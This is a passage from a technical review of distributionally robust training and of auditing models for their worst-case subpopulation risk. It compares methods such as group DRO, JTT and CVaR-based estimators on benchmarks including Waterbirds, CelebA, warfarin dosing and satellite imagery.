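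The algorithm repeatedly picked out the topics with the highest losses, and Sagawa and colleagues found training unstable in some settings. Partly for this reason, their own version updates the weights gradually.

### Groups that a simple rule can describe

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* lets the adversary emphasise only groups that a simple function can pick out. This function is a small network or a single linear layer that works on the main network's features. The researchers also regularised all the networks to keep them from fitting the training data perfectly.

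They compared it with CVaR over individual losses and with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a heavily regularised network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Accuracy in the worst group was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR of individual losses | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Simple groups, linear adversary | 86.4% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
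| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

Without group labels on the training data, limiting the adversary to simple groups closed most of the gap between CVaR and group DRO. But JTT, which has no such limit, did slightly better on all three datasets.

The advantage over JTT appeared when the researchers randomly flipped some training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. The simple-group method then had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and CVaR at various noise levels. The researchers explained the difference with an artificial dataset, on which JTT put most of its extra weight on mislabelled points and the network memorised them. An adversary that could use only a few features put its extra weight on the minority, because no simple rule separates randomly mislabelled points from the rest. On the real images, the simple-group method's highest-weighted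 examples also included a larger share of true minority members than CVaR's. This advantage shrank as the researchers relaxed the limit on the adversary.

Random label flips are the most favourable kind of noise for this method, but real labelling mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, Jo and colleagues point out that Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. A simple function of the features could probably recognise these species, so the adversary could still emphasise the mislabelled examples.

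The simple-group method did almost as well as group DRO when the test included groups left out of the training list. CivilComments normally has 16 groups, each combining one identity mentioned in a comment with whether the comment is toxic. The researchers added combinations of two identities, for a total of 72 groups. Group DRO, which had labels for the original 16, fell from 70.0% to 63.0% in worst-group accuracy. The simple-group method reached 62.5% with the linear adversary and 62.9% with the small network.

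On two datasets where the test data came from new places or times, the linear version of the simple-group method did about as well as ERM. In classifying land use from satellite images, its accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 32.4% for ERM and 30.4% for group DRO. In detecting tumours in tissue from new hospitals, its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 70.6% for ERM, a difference well within measurement error.

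Trimming, as in DORO, is another way to keep outliers from dominating. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend it to models that predict the time until an event such as death. The usual loss for these models compares each patient with everyone still at risk when that patient's event occurs. Changing one patient's weight therefore affects the losses of others, so sorting the losses and dropping the highest is not enough. Their algorithm alternates between lowering the weights of likely outliers and raising those of the hardest fraction α of the remaining data. It improved worst-group performance on two standard survival datasets, for both linear and nonlinear models. Like joint DRO, it targets individual outcomes rather than conditional risks.

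### Changes inside a named group

Group DRO assumes that each group's training examples represent the group well, which is doubtful for a group of 56 photographs. Jo and colleagues let the adversary choose the mixture of groups and move each example's features a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss. The distance is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so it is nearly eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

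They tested this by changing the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, for example, the blond men in the training data wore no glasses and those in the test data did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Group DRO | With shifts inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
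| CelebA, glasses only in the test data | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, different species | 91.7% | 93.7% |

On the original datasets, the two methods performed almost equally well. With glasses, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by nearly 30 points, although the list of groups was complete and every label was correct. The extra protection recovered about 12 of those points and lowered average accuracy by about one point.

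Marginal DRO wouldn't have covered the change either. It protects subpopulations of the training distribution, and reweighting can't produce a blond man with glasses if the training data contain none. Moving the features can approximate new inputs, but the adversary's direction may not resemble the actual change.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a small network that predicts income from the Adult dataset. The six groups combine race with whether a person earns over $50,000. The researchers trained on data in which every education level was equally common and tested on the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 61% for their method, 56% for group DRO and 8% for ERM.

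The adversary incurs a penalty γ for each unit of distance it moves an example. The best results came with γ = 0.0001, which is almost no penalty, so the number and size of the adversary's steps probably limited the shift more than the penalty did. Over the ten runs, the results had a standard deviation of six points for the new method and four for group DRO, so the five-point gain is only suggestive. The gain doesn't depend on one lucky setting, however, because worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for every γ tested.

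### Groups inferred from the data

Labelling every training example by group takes a lot of work, so several methods try to infer the groups from the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues first train the network normally for a short period, then compute the average features of each class. They score every example by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other class's. A waterbird in front of a forest tends to get a low score, because the network still relies on the background. They split the training data at the median score and continue training with penalties that discourage differences between the halves. The higher of the two risks equals the average risk plus half the gap between them, so for a given average risk, a smaller gap means a lower risk on the harder half.

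The hardest half of the data is too large to isolate a small minority. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training photographs show a bird against the unusual background. Even if all 240 fell in the harder half, about 90% of that half would still be ordinary examples.

The method then refits the last layer on group-labelled validation data for several saved versions of the network, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Its accuracies were 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average, 87.0%, is 3.1 points higher than that of the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Most of this lead comes from CivilComments. The comparison uses published figures from experiments with different set-ups.

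The inferred groups seem to have contributed little to the final result. In a controlled comparison on Waterbirds, removing the penalties lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before the last layer was refitted. After refitting, it was 90.7% without the penalties and 90.3% with them. Splitting the data by loss instead of by score gave 91.6%. The three refitted results differ by no more than the variation between runs, so refitting with group labels probably accounts for most of the improvement.

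Inferred groups have done better on tabular data. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. For a new task, it receives the labelled training rows as context. To classify a new row, it gives each context row a weight and adds up the weights for each label. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adjust how one such model, TabPFN-3, assigns these weights. They cluster the training rows separately within each label, treat the clusters as groups and apply group DRO, changing only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model).

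Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Fine-tuning the whole model reached 48.0% with the ordinary objective and 69.0% with group DRO, so most of the gain came from the objective and not from the choice of parameters. Training the small component took 24 seconds on average, compared with 214 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Four other tabular models also improved, by 15 to 22 points.

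The design avoids part of the zero-loss problem by using one part of the training data as context and another to compute the losses, so the model can't reach zero loss by looking up a row's own label. In a simulation with two large and two small groups, the share of prediction weight on context rows from the same group rose from 23% to 56% for a typical member of a small group.

Some of the improvement may come from predicting the rarer label more often, which doesn't require finding any hidden subpopulation. Each evaluation group combines an attribute with a label, so a model that rarely predicts the rarer label scores badly in every group with that label. Clustering within each label and then training for the worst cluster gives the rarer label more weight.

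The benefit was also less consistent for predicting income from US census data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan but fell from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts, where the original model already did relatively well.

### How much do the methods depend on group labels?

A method can train without group labels and still use them to choose settings, such as penalty strength or when to stop training. The next table compares the methods on this point. None of them is strictly marginal DRO, because they all use the outcome as well as the inputs to form groups or choose weights.

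| Work | What it protects | Group labels in training | Group labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* | A fraction of examples that a simple rule can describe | No | Yes, for the main image and text results |
| Konti and colleagues | Named groups and changes inside them | Yes | The main text doesn't specify how the researchers chose γ |
| Jo and colleagues | Named groups and changes inside them | Yes | Yes |
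| Wang and colleagues | The harder half of the examples, then named groups | Not for the features | Yes, and to fit the last layer |
| Kim and colleagues, tabular models | Inferred clusters within each label | No | No |

Tuning can matter as much as the training objective. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports worst-group accuracy when the researchers knew different shares of the group labels in the validation data:

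| Dataset and method | No labels | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, simple groups | 68.9% | 75.2% | 79.4% | 86.1% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 62.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds, CVaR | 63.9% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| CelebA, simple groups | 55.8% | 63.5% | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| CelebA, JTT | 42.1% | 68.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| CelebA, CVaR | 33.6% | 40.4% | 60.4% | 63.2% |

Without group labels, the researchers had to choose the settings with the best average accuracy, which tend to favour the majority. All three methods then did worse on Waterbirds than the 71.0% that the paper reports for ERM. The simple-group method had the highest accuracy without labels on both datasets, but it scored 17 points lower on Waterbirds and 25 points lower on CelebA than it did with a tenth of the labels.

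Results for the same method also differ between papers. Reported worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9%, even excluding the heavily regularised networks, so a difference of two or three points between methods from separate papers is weak evidence that one is better.

XRM, one of the methods in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, uses no group labels for training or tuning. It infers groups and then applies group DRO to them. Its published worst-group accuracy is 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments. The average, 83.1%, is almost the same as the 83.4% for group DRO with full group labels. Each of these datasets has a few strong, known shortcuts, such as the background behind a bird, which probably make its groups easier to infer than those in an ordinary population.

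## How can the worst-case subpopulation of a finished model be measured?

Measuring a finished model's worst-case subpopulation is much easier than training a robust model. During training, every change to the parameters changes the losses, so the learner has to keep re-estimating the conditional risks. Once the model is finished, its loss on each record is fixed, and estimating the conditional risk is an ordinary problem of predicting the loss from the attributes Z. Any prediction method can be used, from linear regression to a neural network.

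The records must be separate from the training data. This also removes the problem of zero loss, because a network that fits every training example perfectly still makes mistakes on new ones.

### From individual losses to a worst-case estimate

Li and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with six steps:

1. Divide the records into K equal parts, called folds, and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a function r̂(Z) that predicts the loss with the smallest squared error. The best such prediction is the conditional risk.
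3. On the same folds, find the threshold q̂ that a share α of the predicted losses exceed.
4. In the fold set aside, average the highest α of the predicted losses, using the CVaR formula.
5. Add a correction based on the actual losses in that fold.
6. Repeat this with each fold in turn and average the K results.

The estimate from one fold is

the minimum over η of [η + (1/α) × the average of max(r̂(Z_i) − η, 0)] + (1/α) × the average of s_i × (ℓ_i − r̂(Z_i)),

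where s_i is 1 if the predicted loss r̂(Z_i) is at least q̂, and 0 otherwise. The first part is called the plug-in estimate, because it treats the predictions as if they were the true conditional risks.

Suppose the fold contains ten people and α is 20%. The two highest predicted losses are 6 and 5, so the plug-in estimate is 5.5. Their actual losses are 9 and 4. The first prediction was too low by 3 and the second was too high by 1, so the correction is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the final estimate is 6.5.

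This is the average of 9 and 4. Whenever the threshold selects exactly a share α of the fold, the corrected estimate equals the average actual loss of the people selected. The fitted function is used only to select the hardest fraction. It is fitted on other people's losses, so it doesn't select anyone because their own loss happened to be high, as joint DRO does.

In large samples the estimate is approximately normally distributed, which gives a confidence interval. The interval is wide when α is small. If the hardest fraction contains 50 people whose losses vary around their conditional risks with standard deviation σ, that variation alone contributes a standard error of about 0.14σ.

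### What the correction repairs

In the earlier case, every loss is 0 or 1 and every conditional risk is 0.5. If the fitted function predicts a random number between 0 and 1 for each person, the plug-in estimate at α = 20% is about 0.9, the average of the highest fifth of these numbers. The corrected estimate is about 0.5, which is right, because the people selected are no harder to predict than anyone else.

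With a better fit, the remaining errors come from putting the wrong people in the hardest fraction. If no prediction is off by more than about e, only people whose true risk is within order e of the threshold can be misplaced. Their share is also of order e, and swapping one of them for another changes the risk by order e. The total error is therefore of order e², whereas the plug-in estimate can be off by e.

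If e shrinks like n^(−1/3), then e² shrinks like n^(−2/3), which is faster than the usual 1/√n sampling error. With 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, e is about 0.046, e² is about 0.002 and 1/√n is 0.01. The error from the fit is then smaller than the sampling error, so the estimate is about as accurate as if the analyst had known the conditional risks.

Li and colleagues prove this under three main conditions. First, the losses must have finite variance, and their variance given Z must be bounded. Second, the largest error in r̂ and the error in the threshold must both shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/3). Third, the conditional risks must be spread smoothly around the threshold, without a large group of people with exactly the same risk.

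If we know only that the conditional risk changes gradually, the best possible rate with d attributes is about n^(−1/(d+2)), which is too slow to meet the second condition even for a single attribute. The result therefore requires the risk to be smoother than that or to have a simple structure that the learner can find.

The correction doesn't fix the estimate if the fitted function fails to identify a hard group. Suppose a fifth of the population has a risk of 0.8 and everyone else has a risk of 0.3. A function that ranks people at random selects an average group, so the corrected estimate is about 0.4 instead of 0.8. In general, the selected people are a subpopulation of size α, and their true risk can't exceed that of the worst subpopulation of that size. The corrected estimate can therefore be too low but not too high, apart from sampling error and small errors in the threshold.

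In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) obtains a similar result for the effect of a policy on the 10% of people it harms most. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the policy, so the analyst has to predict each person's effect from their attributes. The paper's corrected bounds remain valid even if these predictions are wrong.

An auditor can therefore treat a high corrected estimate as good evidence that the model fails some subpopulation, but a low one is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the fit may have missed a group on which it fails. The joint value needs no fit and gives an upper bound, though usually a very pessimistic one.

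### The robustness certificate

The same estimates give the robustness certificate α*, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. The worst-case loss never rises as α grows, so bisection can find α* with little extra work, by checking at each step whether the loss at the interval's midpoint is acceptable.

The certificate can be much less precise than the losses behind it, because when the worst-case loss changes slowly with α, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the subpopulation size. Suppose that conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The hardest share α then has an average risk of 0.6 − 0.3α, so if the highest acceptable risk is 0.5, α* is 33%. If the estimated risks are all 0.03 too low, the certificate is 23%, and if they are all 0.03 too high, it is 43%.

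Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating α*. The analyst first chooses a minimum subpopulation size of interest. With high probability, either the true α* is below that minimum or the estimate's relative error is at most a quantity that grows as the curve gets flatter.

The estimate of the certificate uses the plug-in values without the correction. If the fitted function smooths away the highest risks, the estimated certificate will be too small and the model will look safer than it is. Computing the corrected loss at the estimated α* would be a sensible check.

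### Choosing a warfarin model

The right dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and a wrong dose can cause serious side effects. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose.

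Earlier research had found that a linear model predicts the dose at least as well on average as more complicated models. Its worst-case loss also stayed close to those of the other three models for subpopulations as small as 5%, so there was no sign that it achieved its average by fitting typical patients and neglecting unusual ones. This is a good reason to prefer the linear model, which is also the easiest for a doctor to understand.

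None of the four models did well on the hardest patients. At α = 5%, the loss was up to six times the average.

The sixfold figure may overstate how much harder the worst group is. If the errors followed the same normal distribution for every patient, no group would be harder than any other, but the highest 5% of individual squared errors would still average about 5.6 times the mean. A fitted function that mostly reproduced this random variation could therefore give a plug-in estimate of nearly the same size. The 2021 conference version of the paper by Li and colleagues, which has no correction term, already reported the sixfold figure. The figure may still be right, since a well-tuned fit would avoid most of this problem. The average actual loss of the patients with the highest predicted losses would show whether they are really that much harder.

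### Choosing a satellite-image model

Li and colleagues used satellite images to test whether the measure can identify in advance a model that will still perform well in later years. They estimated worst-case losses on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then evaluated the same models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

Three of the models started from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two of these are DenseNets, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty meant to make the model learn features that work equally well in every setting. The third is a DPN-68. The fourth is based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions. Its parameters are a weighted average of those of the original CLIP network (60%) and a version adapted to satellite images (40%). The researchers chose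 this mixture to match the accuracy of the other models.

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

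The four models had similar accuracy on the older images. DenseNet with IRM had the lowest average loss, so an analyst who looked only at those images might choose it. On the worst-case measure, the CLIP-based model was clearly best, and its lead grew as α got smaller. On the later images, it was the most accurate both overall and in Africa, where all four models did worst.

Two further comparisons gave the same result. The researchers made new CLIP mixtures to match two weaker networks in accuracy and average loss. At α = 10%, the worst-case loss was 3.47 for the first CLIP mixture and 5.05 for the network it matched. For the second pair, the losses were 3.54 and 6.07. On later images, the CLIP mixtures were more accurate than the first and second networks by five and three percentage points, respectively.

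The models' losses are less comparable than they seem. The CLIP-based model originally had an average loss of 1.6. To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues changed its temperature, a setting that makes all predicted probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class is most probable. The change seems to have made the probabilities much flatter, since the model's loss is only 0.3 higher in Africa than on the older images, although its accuracy is 23 points lower. Flatter probabilities limit how much a mistake can add to the loss. Giving all 62 kinds of land use equal probability would produce a loss of 4.13 on every image, and the three other models had higher losses than that in Africa.

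The measure may therefore have reflected overconfidence as much as poor recognition of certain places. Adjusting the temperature of all four models would have been a fairer test. But temperature can't explain the later differences in accuracy, so the recommended model really was better.

The researchers included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had found it robust on this dataset, so they had reason to expect the result. The later images are also not a subpopulation of the earlier ones, since they include many more pictures of African housing, for example. The measure gave a useful warning about a change that its guarantee doesn't cover, but there were too few comparisons to tell how often it would do so.

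Neither application clearly tests the correction. According to the paper's appendix, the satellite estimates are an average of two plug-in values. In a simulation with 1,000 to 256,000 records, the estimates approached the true value of 0.647, but this simulation also used the plug-in version, and with a single attribute.

### The dispute over a rival estimator

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, proposed a very similar estimator at about the same time as the conference version of Li and colleagues' paper. It also fits the conditional risk on some folds and corrects it with actual losses from another. The main difference is that Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the threshold η on the fitting folds and insert it into the formula, whereas Li and colleagues search for the best η again on the held-out fold.

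Li and colleagues argue that the rival estimator needs a second correction, for errors in the threshold, and that the proof of its claimed 1/√n accuracy is faulty. They point out that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the slope of a minimum or maximum, but the estimator's formula no longer contains a minimisation.

The criticism of the estimator itself seems mistaken, at least when the conditional risks are spread smoothly around the threshold η, as both papers assume. The correct threshold minimises the CVaR formula, so the formula's slope is zero there and a small error in η has almost no effect. Suppose the conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α is 20%. The correct threshold is then 0.8 and the worst-case risk is 0.9. The formula gives 0.901 with a threshold of 0.82 and 0.904 with a threshold of 0.84. Doubling the error in the threshold therefore quadruples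 the error in the worst-case risk, as it should for a corrected estimator.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also conclude in their appendix that threshold errors have no first-order effect. The two papers give the same formula for each record's influence on the estimate in large samples, which implies the same confidence intervals. Citing Danskin's theorem may still be a flaw in the written proof, but it doesn't make the result false.

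The rival method can also hold part of the population fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues used this to examine a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They kept the patients' demographics and disease status the same and varied only which patients received a laboratory test. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital. The estimated worst-case subpopulation that made up 39% of the data also had a testing rate of 23%. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subpopulation and well inside its 95% interval.

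The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals in the same network, and the theory guarantees only that accuracy will be no lower than the estimate. Attributes with only a few possible values violate the smoothness condition, so the researchers added a tiny random number to each predicted loss to break ties. This changes the worst-case value by no more than the largest number added.

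### Where the estimate can mislead

The choice of Z matters as much here as in training, because the estimate can't reveal a group that Z doesn't distinguish. But trying several versions of Z takes little computation, since each requires only a new fit.

A very flexible adversary may produce a group that could never occur. In a medical testing example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the unrestricted worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Looking at who is in the hardest fraction helps evaluators judge whether the group is realistic. Kallus suggests reporting what share of its members belong to sensitive groups, or fitting a simple model that predicts membership.

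A poor fit is harder to notice. In the satellite study, the fitted function never predicted losses as high as DenseNet's most extreme losses. Some of this gap is expected because a conditional risk is an average, but Li and colleagues warn that simple fits may consistently underestimate the risk in the tail.

They also prove a bound that holds for any sample size and depends on the number of attributes only through the quality of the fit. For losses between 0 and B, the error in each fold is with high probability at most

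(2/α) × [√(excess error of the fit) + approximation error + C × B × (K/n)^(1/4)].

The excess error is how much larger the fitted function's squared error is, when predicting new losses, than that of the best function of its type. The approximation error is the distance between that best function and the true conditional risk. C is a constant that also depends on the required probability. The analyst can use a large neural network for the fit and the bound still applies, but the bound is loose. With losses between 0 and 1 and α = 5%, an excess error of 0.0001 adds 0.4 to the bound.

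Very small subpopulations are the hardest case. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a regularised fit may smooth over a rare region with high losses. Suppose that 20 people in a dataset of 2,000 have a risk of 0.9, and the learner averages them with 80 similar people whose risk is 0.2. It then predicts 0.34 for all 100. At α = 1%, the corrected estimate would also be about 0.34, because the fit does not distinguish those 20 people from the other 80.
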